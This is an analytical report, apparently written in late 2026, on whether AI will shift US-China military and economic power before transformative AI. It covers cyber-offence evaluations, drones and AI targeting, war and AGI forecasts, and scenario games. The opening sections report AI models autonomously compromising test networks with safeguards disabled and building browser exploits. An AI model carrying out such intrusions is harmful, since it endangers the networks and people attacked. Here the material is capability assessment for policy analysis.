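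The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so it would probably succeed at least 78% of the time on this network, but the result is much weaker evidence about other networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with the model. A government that had the model's weights could do the same, so this last condition matters less for judging what states could do than what criminals could do.

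Results on real software are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category, and the best-protected military systems may resemble those challenges more than they resemble a company network.

These results would favour the United States if American companies alone could achieve them. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so outsiders can measure how far behind they are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap in October for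 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, matched an American model from June on three new cyber ranges.

The gap looks smaller on general tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, while the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. All these figures compare released models, but American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese laboratories may have some too.

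A lead of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, while its successor completed it every time. Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't complete AISI's hardest range, and neither did the American model it matched. One country may therefore be able to do something for a few months that its rival can't, though the same evidence suggests that the rival will probably be able to do it within the year.

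Publishing weights also spreads the capability well beyond the great powers. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but that had not yet reached users. The same attempt on Chrome failed. A middle power or a criminal group could now afford attacks that used to need a team of specialists.

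Governments appear to be using such tools already. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors deployed autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the American government, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The reports also do not show what the intruders gained.

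Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert sees the strain partly as a sign that the system is working, because more people are trying to fix the internet's software. The balance between attack and defence may depend on how quickly each country installs the repairs. A bank can update its servers overnight, but a water company may have equipment that nobody has updated for ten years.

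AI has changed what a state can do in cyber operations and how cheaply, but it has not yet visibly changed relations between the United States and China. Both could already break into many of each other's networks, and an intrusion affects a war only if it does lasting damage at the right moment. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) warns that models like Mythos could widen the gap between states overnight, but also says China is likely to develop comparable technology.

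### Drones and faster targeting

In Ukraine, AI has mainly helped drones hit their targets when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes drones that use onboard cameras and computers to lock onto a moving target and finish the attack alone. They can also aim at a tank's weak points more reliably than most human pilots. More than 200 Ukrainian companies help make AI-powered drones. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces took a Russian position using only unmanned machines, which Späth calls a first in military history.

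If AI guidance raised the hit rate of drones under jamming from 20% to 60%, an army would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of five, which would have the same effect as tripling its drone production. This could make up for some of the weakness of a country with few factories. But if its opponent copied the guidance, the side with more factories would be ahead again. Guidance software is fairly easy to copy, and Russia also uses AI in its drones. China has more factories than the United States, so it would have the advantage unless American software stayed well ahead.

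Ukraine has used drones to hold off a larger state, but AI's contribution is hard to isolate. Most drones in the war have had human pilots, and Ukraine has also relied on artillery, foreign money and Western intelligence.

AI has had a larger effect on how armies choose targets. According to Späth, Israel's army could identify about 100 targets a day in Gaza with AI, compared with 50 a year before it used AI. In February 2026 the American Maven system, which by then used Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. In an earlier test, a cell of 20 people using Maven chose targets as fast as the 2,000-person cell in the 2003 war against Iraq.

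These figures measure activity rather than success. A longer list of targets can contain more mistakes, and destroying the targets may not achieve the aim of the war. If 20 people each worked 12 hours to check 1,000 targets, they could spend about 14 minutes on each. Iran was also a much weaker opponent, and the United States would have controlled the air without Maven. Against China, which can shoot at American aircraft, satellites and bases, a shortage of missiles might limit the campaign long before a shortage of targets did.

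DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon plans to bring its drone efforts together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, and that an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. That is more than five years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where both armies had come to rely on drones. The plan fits the diffusion account, in which reorganisation takes longer than invention. It suggests what American commanders expect, but the command has no record yet.

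### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Inspectors can count warheads, but nobody can tell from outside a data centre what its AI can do. A country can copy a model onto thousands of machines in hours. Pruet and colleagues point out that a small data centre might make an important discovery that an adversary has almost no chance of seeing.

Models can now think for longer before they answer, so their test scores depend on how much computing the tester uses. Pruet and colleagues note that many tasks that are impossible with little computing become possible with more. A government in a crisis might use a thousand times as much computing as a testing institute, so the institute's scores could understate what the government can do with the same model.

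Counting chips does not solve the problem either. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, yet China's best models are only months behind. Chan attributes this to efficient design, smuggled chips, rented computers abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Computing power may matter more for how many copies of a model a country can run than for how good the model is. Suppose one country has seven units of computing power and its model needs one unit per copy, while another has one unit and an equally good model that needs half a unit per copy. The first country can run seven copies, three and a half times as many as the second, which can run two.

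Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures that would capture some of this, though nobody publishes figures for either. They are sustained AI output (National Inference Compute) and the time needed to redirect computers in an emergency (Compute Mobilization Latency). In a 60-day crisis, a country that needs 90 days to redirect its data centres gets no help from them, however many it has, while a rival with a tenth of the computing power that needs only two days can use it for the other 58.

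A lead in AI is useful only if it lasts longer than it takes to put new models to use. With a five-month lead, a cyber unit that can adopt a new model in one month has four months to exploit it. An air force that needs two years to put a new drone into production has no advantage left by the time the drone arrives, if its rival can build just as quickly. JPMorganChase sees China's emphasis on adoption as a bet that wide use will matter more than having the best models. Späth expects cheaper models to keep catching up within months unless companies find a way to prevent imitation.

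### Early signs of a shift

JPMorganChase argues for watching leading indicators instead of comparing the two countries at a single moment. The indicators below should move before a war or a change in economic growth reveals a shift in power. The thresholds are rough judgements because there is no past case to calculate them from.

| Indicator | Threshold | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between American and Chinese models in cyber tests | More than 12 months, or a Chinese lead, in two successive rounds of tests | About 4 to 7 months |
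| Attacks on networks with active defenders | One country's models succeed at least half the time and its rival's rarely do | AISI's hardest range has no active defenders |
| Ratio of American to Chinese AI computing | Doubles or halves within two years | About 7 to 1 |
| Time from a model's release to routine military use | Under 3 months in one country and over 12 in the other | No public figures |
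| Drones needed for each hit against a capable opponent | One side needs fewer than half as many for six months | No reliable comparison |
| Manufacturing growth in industries that use AI heavily | 5 percentage points a year above the earlier trend for two years, in one country only | China leads for older reasons |

The threshold for cyber tests is a 12-month lead because most leads measured so far have been shorter than the time a large organisation takes to change how it works. A year would give even a slow military some time to use its lead. The second indicator may be more informative, since an attack that works against people actively defending against it is closer to what happens in war. For computing, a single large shipment or a delayed generation of chips could change the ratio for a few months, so a short-lived change would not mean much.

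The manufacturing threshold is likely to be reached last, because factories take years to build. An ordinary boom could also lift growth, so attributing the rise to AI would require evidence that the fastest-growing plants were the ones that had adopted it. But this sign would matter most in a long war, because it would mean AI had started to change how many ships, drones and shells a country could make.

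Some thresholds will be crossed even though the balance of power has not moved. If each of the six had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the errors were independent, there would be a 47% chance of at least one false alarm that year and about an 11% chance of two or more. A government would therefore do better to wait until two thresholds had been crossed before changing its plans, unless the first was for a cyber capability that threatened its nuclear command systems.

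A state with a real advantage would also have good reason to hide it. Outsiders can compare American and Chinese models this closely only because Chinese companies publish their models' weights. If they stopped, public estimates of the gap would become much less reliable, and the sudden secrecy would be a reason to examine the other indicators more closely.

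## Forecasts of war and of transformative AI

Most current forecasts give AGI a higher probability in any given year than a great-power war, so AGI would probably come first. But some experts expect AGI so late that a war could easily come before it. Simple arithmetic on the two kinds of forecast gives a probability that each comes first, but only a rough one, because AI and war affect each other.

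### War around the time of AGI

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probabilities for future events into a community forecast. Its question series *Five Years After AGI* (2024) generally assumes that AGI has not caused human extinction. The series includes *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) and *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024). Older questions have a fixed end date, including *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* and *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic* (2021), which covers conflicts that kill at least 100 people.

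| Event | Probability | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| World War III, five years after AGI | 8% | 60 | Late 2025 |
| Nuclear deterrence no longer holds, five years after AGI | 30% | 34 | October 2025 |
| An AI company is a military power, five years after AGI | 6% | 59 | November 2025 |
| US-China conflict with at least 100 deaths before 2050 | 49% | 87 | Late 2025 |
| China-Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths before 2050 | 70% | 140 | Late 2025 |
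| World War III before 2050 | 22% | About 3,300 | October 2025 |

Around the start of 2025, the community gave a 10% chance of a world war within five years of AGI, a 10% chance of an AI company becoming a military power and a 44.5% chance of the US-China conflict. Forecasters have therefore become slightly less worried about the period after AGI and slightly more worried about a conflict between the US and China.

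The events differ greatly in size. To count as a world war before 2050, a conflict must kill at least 10 million people and involve countries with more than 30% of world output or half of world population. Sinking one warship could kill 100 people, which would be enough to resolve the US-China question "yes", though most people would not call that a great-power war.

A 22% chance of a world war before 2050 is about 1% a year, or 5% over five years. The 8% for the years around AGI is higher, which suggests that forecasters expect AGI to make a world war somewhat more likely. But only 60 people answered the AGI question, and they may differ from the 3,300 who answered the one about 2050. Read literally, the title of the AGI question also covers a world war that starts before AGI, so we can't tell from the 8% which forecasters expect to come first.

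The Institute for Law & AI argues that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who develops it. Forecasters put the chance that AGI breaks deterrence at 30%, almost four times the chance of a world war. Even if every world war followed a failure of deterrence, only about a quarter of those failures would lead to a world war. On these figures, a great power could well lose the protection of its nuclear weapons without anyone attacking it, which would be a very large shift in power that no count of wars would include.

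Foreign-policy experts sound gloomier. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey of 447 of them from late 2025. Of the respondents, 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, more than 40% expected a world war and 58% expected AGI, all by 2036. However, these are shares of people rather than probabilities. If every respondent thought an attack on Taiwan was 55% likely, all of them might have said they expected one.

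### When AGI might arrive

The best-known AGI forecast is also on Metaculus, in Matthew Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against expert questioners, score 90% on a broad test of knowledge, solve programming problems and control a robot that assembles a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

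The last column of the table below gives the constant yearly chance that would produce each forecast.

| Forecast | Median date for AGI | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | April 2030 | 13% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2033 | 8% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | September 2032 | 10% |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | November 2030 | 15% |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | February 2033 | 10% |
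| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Late 2050s | 2% |

The figure for September 2026 comes from a reader's comment on a post by the AI Futures Project, so it is less certain than the others. About 1,900 people had contributed to the Metaculus forecast by mid-2026, and half of their combined probability lay between March 2028 and October 2036.

The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047. The gap between the panel and Metaculus may be partly due to their definitions, since the panel's AGI doesn't need a robot but must do office work better and more cheaply than people.

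People who build detailed models of AI progress expect transformative AI sooner. The AI Futures Project, a research group to which Kokotajlo belongs, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in a scenario the group had published in 2025. At 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, so they exclude delays caused by a war.

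AGI might also arrive some time before transformative AI. In mid-2026, 35 Metaculus forecasters expected the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. At that rate, output would double in about ten years, far slower than the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closer to a forecast of transformative AI itself. Its experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% that it would matter as much as agriculture or the rise of humans. If the Industrial Revolution ranks between electricity and agriculture in importance, these forecasts imply a 35% to 70% chance of transformative AI by 2040, or roughly 3% to 8% a year.

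### A base rate for great-power war

Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years. Stephen Clare starts from this rate, about 2% a year, in *Great power conflict*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If the rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one such war in the next 80 years would be 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. Allison's list of 16 cases cannot be used to calculate a yearly rate because it counts rivalries.

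Clare thinks this is probably too high, since nuclear weapons, trade, democracy and international institutions may have made such wars rarer since 1945. In an earlier calculation, he compared the hypothesis that the risk is still 2% a year with the hypothesis that it fell by 80% after the Second World War, to 0.4%. Without counting the long peace itself as evidence, he gave the first a 65% chance and the second 35%.

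He then took the peace into account. Seventy-seven years without a great-power war had a 21% chance of happening under constant risk and a 73% chance under the lower risk. By Bayes' rule, the probability of constant risk becomes

(0.65 × 0.21) / (0.65 × 0.21 + 0.35 × 0.73) ≈ 35%.

The probability that the lower risk is correct is now 65%. Over the 77 years to the end of the century, the chance of war is 79% under constant risk and 27% under the lower risk. The weighted average is about 45%, and the same method gives 22% by 2050.

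The result is not very sensitive to Clare's starting point. It rises to 55% if he initially gives constant risk an 80% chance, and falls to 35% if he gives it 40%. The Korean War, in which Chinese and American soldiers fought each other until 1953, is a bigger problem. Counting it as a great-power war would interrupt the 77-year peace and favour the hypothesis of constant risk.

Clare later raised his estimate to about one in three before 2050, after also considering current tensions and the ways leaders might blunder into war or choose it. He considers any estimate from 10% to 50% over the coming decades reasonable. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a direct great-power conflict this century at 23.5%, about half of Clare's 45%.

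### Which would come first

Suppose a great-power war has a constant yearly chance *w*, transformative AI has a constant yearly chance *a*, and neither affects the other. War then comes first with probability *w*/(*w* + *a*). If the yearly chances are 2% for war and 10% for AI, this is 2/12, or about 17%.

Counting in whole years gives nearly the same result. War comes first 15% of the time, AI comes first 83% of the time, and both arrive in the same year 2% of the time.

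| Yearly chance of war | AI at 2% a year | AI at 5% | AI at 10% | AI at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 33% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| 2% | 50% | 29% | 17% | 9% |
| 4% | 67% | 44% | 29% | 17% |

Clare's estimate of a one in three chance of war before 2050 is equivalent to about 1.5% a year. If AGI is used as a proxy for transformative AI, the chance that war comes first is 13% with the latest Metaculus forecast and 43% with the Forecasting Research Institute's. This chance depends more on which of the two AI forecasts is used than on which of Clare's two estimates of war is used.

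A constant yearly chance is a fairly realistic assumption. If the yearly chance stays the same, the mid-2026 Metaculus median implies a one-in-four chance that AGI arrives within 1.8 years and a three-in-four chance that it arrives within 8.8 years. Forecasters gave about 1.8 and 10.4 years for the same odds. A constant 2% a year also fits the institute's panel fairly well.

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive makes war more likely to come first than a single best guess implies, so the formula should be applied to each AI forecast before averaging. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of transformative AI is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. War comes first 50% of the time in the slow case and 10% of the time in the fast case, so its overall chance of coming first is 30%. Averaging the two AI forecasts to 10% before using the formula would give only 17%.

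### When AI raises the risk of war

The formula also assumes that the two events are independent, which is unlikely. Metaculus users list the approach of AGI as a factor that makes a world war before 2050 more likely, and Clare thinks AI could give leaders a motive for preventive war. Such wars would cluster in the years just before transformative AI.

If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and the risk of war is 2% a year, the chance that war comes first is 17%. If the risk of war instead rises to 6% a year in the last three years before transformative AI arrives, that chance rises to about 25%. A war that came first would not show that weaker AI had already shifted power.

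AI could also lower the risk of war, for example if better intelligence prevented a false alarm. A war, most obviously one over Taiwan, could itself change how fast AI develops.

### Taiwan's chips and a war over the island

The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making logic chips below 10 nanometres, the most advanced kind. They later estimated its share in 2022 at 69%, with South Korea holding the rest. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47% by 2032 as new plants opened, mainly in the United States.

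These figures understate how much AI chips depend on Taiwan, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading designs, including Nvidia's. In October 2025 TSMC and Nvidia showed the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made at a plant in Arizona, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins them to their memory.

A war could stop the supply of most new chips, though it would not destroy those already in data centres elsewhere. World AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would bring it to about six times its present size in two years. If a war cut the supply of new chips by 80% for those two years, capacity would only double, leaving it at a third of the expected level and about 15 months behind the earlier trend. The delay would be longer if plants in Taiwan took years to rebuild.

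In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, forecasters and experts thought that a military threat from China might compel the US government to launch its own advanced AI project. The study also found that the government had led 57% of past projects on technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of past AI developments.

A government could not quickly replace TSMC's factories, however much it spent, but it could pool the computers its companies already had. If the largest American developer controlled a quarter of the country's AI computing, pooling all of it would give one project four times as much as that developer had. That increase is equal to about 18 months of normal growth, enough to offset the 15-month delay for that project while everyone else fell behind. The government would have to take computers from paying customers, and the project would need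 the best researchers from rival companies.

Traders in a small play-money prediction market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, lean towards delay, giving an 18% chance that a war would bring AGI closer. Only 15 people had traded, and the market relies on the Metaculus AGI forecast, so it would measure a change in opinion rather than in AI. Still, delay seems more likely if the war damaged chip factories or closed sea routes for long. A short blockade that frightened governments but left the factories intact could bring AGI closer.

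These effects do not change which event came first, because the war would already have happened, but expecting them could change the forecasts used in the calculation. Metaculus forecasters presumably allow for a Taiwan war when they choose a date for AGI. According to the Longterm Wiki, such a war was the factor with the most votes on the AGI question in March 2026. If forecasters expect a war to delay AGI, their median is somewhat later than it would be if they assumed peace. The yearly chance of AI before any war is then slightly higher than the table suggests, and the chance of war coming first is slightly lower.

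### How reliable the forecasts are

Some of the questions have very few forecasters. The forecast probability that an AI company would become a military power fell from 10% to 6% between January and November 2025, while the number of forecasters rose by only four. In January, the middle half of the answers on Metaculus ranged from 5% to 26%, a wide disagreement that the 10% figure did not show.

According to FutureSearch (2026), nearly all the prominent forecasters it followed moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and all those who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. They were reacting to the same news and probably to one another, so more forecasters do not necessarily provide more independent opinions. Even with the risk of war fixed at 2%, the swings in the Metaculus forecast since February 2025 would move the chance of war coming first between about 12% and 20%.

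The wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as the forecasters' judgement. Matthew Barnett's 2020 question, *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, counted any war between two of the world's ten largest military spenders. It resolved in April 2024, while the community's median was July 2035. This was probably because Ukraine, which was fighting Russia, had become one of the ten largest spenders, though few people would call it a great power. A replacement question uses output, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council instead of military spending. Its median is April 2045, from only 19 forecasters.

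The Samotsvety forecasters put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at 25%, slightly higher than their 23.5% for any direct great-power conflict. These figures are consistent only if a war that bad could happen without direct conflict between great powers, and the forecasters were unsure whether it could.

Forecasters who are wrong about 2050 will not find out for more than two decades, and after a world war people might no longer score forecasts. Metaculus also plans to resolve the questions about nuclear deterrence and AI companies on 1 January 2036, which may be too early. If AGI arrives in February 2033, the fifth anniversary of its arrival will fall two years after that date.

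In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues compared judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 with what happened over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no such advantage in predicting changes to national borders. Expertise may therefore help with only some questions about the balance of power. Both results are weak evidence about forecasts of AGI, because there are no earlier cases of AGI to learn from.

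Short-term AI forecasts are easier to check, and a recent one may turn out to be too cautious. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said a task that would take a person 3.4 hours. A test result published on 8 May, before the survey closed, put Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left. This one result is a reason to give the slowest column of the table slightly less weight, though it does not prove that the panel's date for AGI is too late.

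The forecasts are most useful for ruling out extreme views. Anyone certain that war will come before transformative AI must assume a very high risk of war or a very late date for AI, and few forecasters accept either. On middling assumptions, the chance that war will come first is roughly one in ten to one in four, and those who dismiss the possibility have to explain why that is too small to prepare for.

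### Questions that forecasters have not answered

Power can shift without war, so the chance of a shift before transformative AI could be much higher than the chance of a war. When Aylward and colleagues asked about power directly in their survey, 58% of respondents expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036, and nearly three-quarters expected the United States to be the leading military power. But respondents did not say how much of any change they would attribute to AI.

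In mid-2026, Metaculus users gave an 11% chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project, and an 87% chance that it will be part of a for-profit company. But they also expected a project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes to begin around February 2028. Both forecasts could be right if the state joins late or pays companies to do the work.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) collected forecasts about AI in nuclear command systems, tension between the United States and China, and the use of nuclear weapons, mostly over five years. These are closer to the mechanisms that could cause a war, but they are not tied to the arrival of AGI. More useful questions would include the following:

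- Will a US-China conflict kill at least 1,000 people before the Metaculus AGI question resolves?
- What is the chance of such a conflict by 2035 if AGI arrives before 2032, and what is it if AGI does not?
- Will one country lead the other by more than 12 months in cyber tests, in two successive rounds, before AGI?
- Before AGI, will the United States, Russia or China announce a major change to its nuclear forces because AI has made its submarines or mobile missiles easier to find?
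- If China blockades or attacks Taiwan, how much AI computing will the world have two years later, compared with the trend before the war?

The first question would measure the order of events without any assumption about independence. The second would show how strongly forecasters think AI and war are connected, though a difference between its two answers would not prove that AI was the cause. The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar design in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), in which its panel estimated risks under different speeds of AI progress.

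AI systems could answer hundreds of such questions cheaply, but *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that top human forecasters on Metaculus were still beating individual AI systems in May 2026. The cyber question is probably the best to start with, because testing institutes already publish the results needed to resolve it, and forecasters could learn within a year or two whether their early answers were accurate.

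## Scenarios, war games and simulated crises

Forecasts give probabilities for a war or for AGI but seldom describe how one might lead to the other. Researchers fill in the steps with written scenarios, exercises with human players, and simulated crises between AI models. Their main weakness is that an author or game designer has often decided beforehand that there will be a race, so a race in the result is weak evidence that one will happen.

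### A government AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays forecast that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, companies come close to AGI first, for commercial reasons. Washington and Beijing then realise what is at stake, the American government takes charge of the work, and superintelligence gives the winner a decisive lead. Rivalry therefore draws the government in before transformative AI arrives, but nearly all of the shift in power comes afterwards.

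The deadline for this forecast has not passed. In December 2026 the American government was still relying on private companies and a voluntary accord, so a project would have to start from very little. Metaculus users expect a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo to begin around February 2028, which is within Aschenbrenner's window.

Aschenbrenner's expectations about China are easier to compare with events. In 2024 Situational Awareness rated the best Chinese models no better than those of second-tier American laboratories. He expected better algorithms to give the Americans an advantage equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as large, but warned that China would match them by theft unless security improved. By late 2026 Chinese models were only months behind. This supports his warning only if theft explains the small gap, and the causes that Chan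 lists, such as efficient design, are at least as likely. His prediction allowed for either a large or a small gap, so neither outcome could have counted strongly against it.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional timeline in which an American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. From the beginning, OpenBrain wants to beat both its American competitors and DeepCent, China's leading AI company.

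In 2026 China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, commits to the AI race. He begins to nationalise AI research and sends more than 80% of new chips to a single site beside a nuclear power plant. Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. Chinese intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's model, but perhaps only once, so the leadership has to choose between stealing it now and waiting for a better one. The agencies eventually steal its successor. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's bureaucracy makes it slow to adopt OpenBrain's AI. Weaker AI therefore intensifies the rivalry without giving either army much of an advantage, and power shifts only once AI research is largely automated.

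| Prediction | Date in the story | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing | 2026 | Close: China received about 10% of the computing added since 2022 |
| The best Chinese company is about six months behind | 2026 | Close: published Chinese models are about three to seven months behind |
| AI makes the leading company's research on algorithms 50% faster | Early 2026 | Probably the right direction, but outsiders have no agreed measure |
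| China starts to nationalise AI research and pools almost half its AI computing | 2026 | No public sign |
| The Pentagon quietly begins to hire the leading company | Late 2026 | Happened earlier, and led to a public dispute with Anthropic |

The technical predictions have been more accurate than the political ones. In the story, China has to smuggle advanced chips, but in reality it could buy some legally for much of 2026, and the two governments began discussing the dangers of AI.

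Events may be following the scenario, but more slowly. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced it, thought events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and it later raised its estimate to 70–90%. At those speeds, the roughly 20 months between publication and December 2026 would correspond to the scenario's first 13 to 18 months. These end between May and October 2026, around the time China's leader changes his mind. The absence of a nationalised Chinese project is therefore only weak evidence against the scenario. China's small orders of American chips are somewhat better evidence.

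According to the AI 2027 website, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for these events when they published, but their median dates were later. In April 2026 one of them, Eli Lifland, still put his median for the automated coder in mid-2030, two years after Kokotajlo's. AI 2027 also has a second, more hopeful ending based on roughly the same premises. Even a well-informed scenario is unlikely to come true in full. If it had ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance of all ten happening would be only 11%.

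### Eight worlds after AGI

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight possible worlds. It sorts them by who gains power and by whether one developer dominates the field or several share it.

| Outcome | Several developers | One dominant developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
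| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| The United States and its adversaries both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The report assumes that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and examines who benefits. It therefore barely addresses whether weaker AI would shift power first. Its scenarios illustrate long-run outcomes rather than offer dated forecasts, so events up to 2026 cannot confirm or refute them.

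Pavel and colleagues chose the worlds for their impact rather than their likelihood, so it would be a mistake to give each a one-in-eight chance. They tested drafts in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and acknowledge that this may have led them to overlook other influences. The third row of the table is probably the most useful, because people arguing about whether Washington or Beijing will win tend to leave out the possibility that both lose power to someone else.

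### The Intelligence Rising games

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams lead governments and technology companies through the development of advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025) from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, and many students. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

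The standard game has two government teams and two company teams, such as China, the United States, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions, openly or in secret, and divides its research among projects on a technology tree with four levels. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and the facilitator then decides the results, often with dice. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which corresponds to transformative AI as defined here. When a team deploys it, another dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

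When all research was public, companies almost always raced. Governments usually competed by backing companies, and in a large minority of games they tried to nationalise the companies. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop AI together, at least one team usually cheated. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to control its chip factories. These invasions slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

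Military force usually mattered little until the last stage. In quite a few games the runner-up then attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, and in a few games teams used nuclear weapons. Cyber power mattered earlier, because teams used it to steal research. Occasionally one side gained such a large cyber advantage that the game ended before anyone had built transformative AI, which was the closest the games came to an early and decisive shift in power.

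The rules made a race likely. Military, cyber and soft power all counted towards winning. The designers also arranged for companies to outpace governments unless governments acted early, and made AI advance faster than their median forecasts. They later found this faster pace surprisingly accurate. Countries without advanced AI research had no team, because early trials suggested they would have little influence on the outcome.

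No team ever delayed deployment because of safety concerns, and of all the results this one depends least on these rules. The facilitator explicitly offered the option to delay in almost all games, and many players were already worried about AI safety. Even so, a player who waits gives up a chance of winning and gets no safer world in return, whereas a real leader would have to live with the consequences.

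The evidence also depends heavily on the facilitators, who helped design the game, judged what happened in it and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so phrases such as "quite a few games" cannot be turned into percentages. The players came mainly from Europe and the United States, so their portrayal of China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States shows how Western players imagine Beijing, rather than how Beijing would behave.

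### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises present players with a single crisis instead of a long race. Acting as senior American officials, the players discuss the options and recommend a response to the president. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and foreign partners, but the published results cover far fewer runs. Predd and colleagues report on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another.

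In Two Moonshots, American intelligence first reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then tells the government that its own system has reached AGI and asks for help. The exercise can show how Americans might respond if they believed China had started such a programme, but not how likely China is to start one, because the designers built that decision into the scenario.

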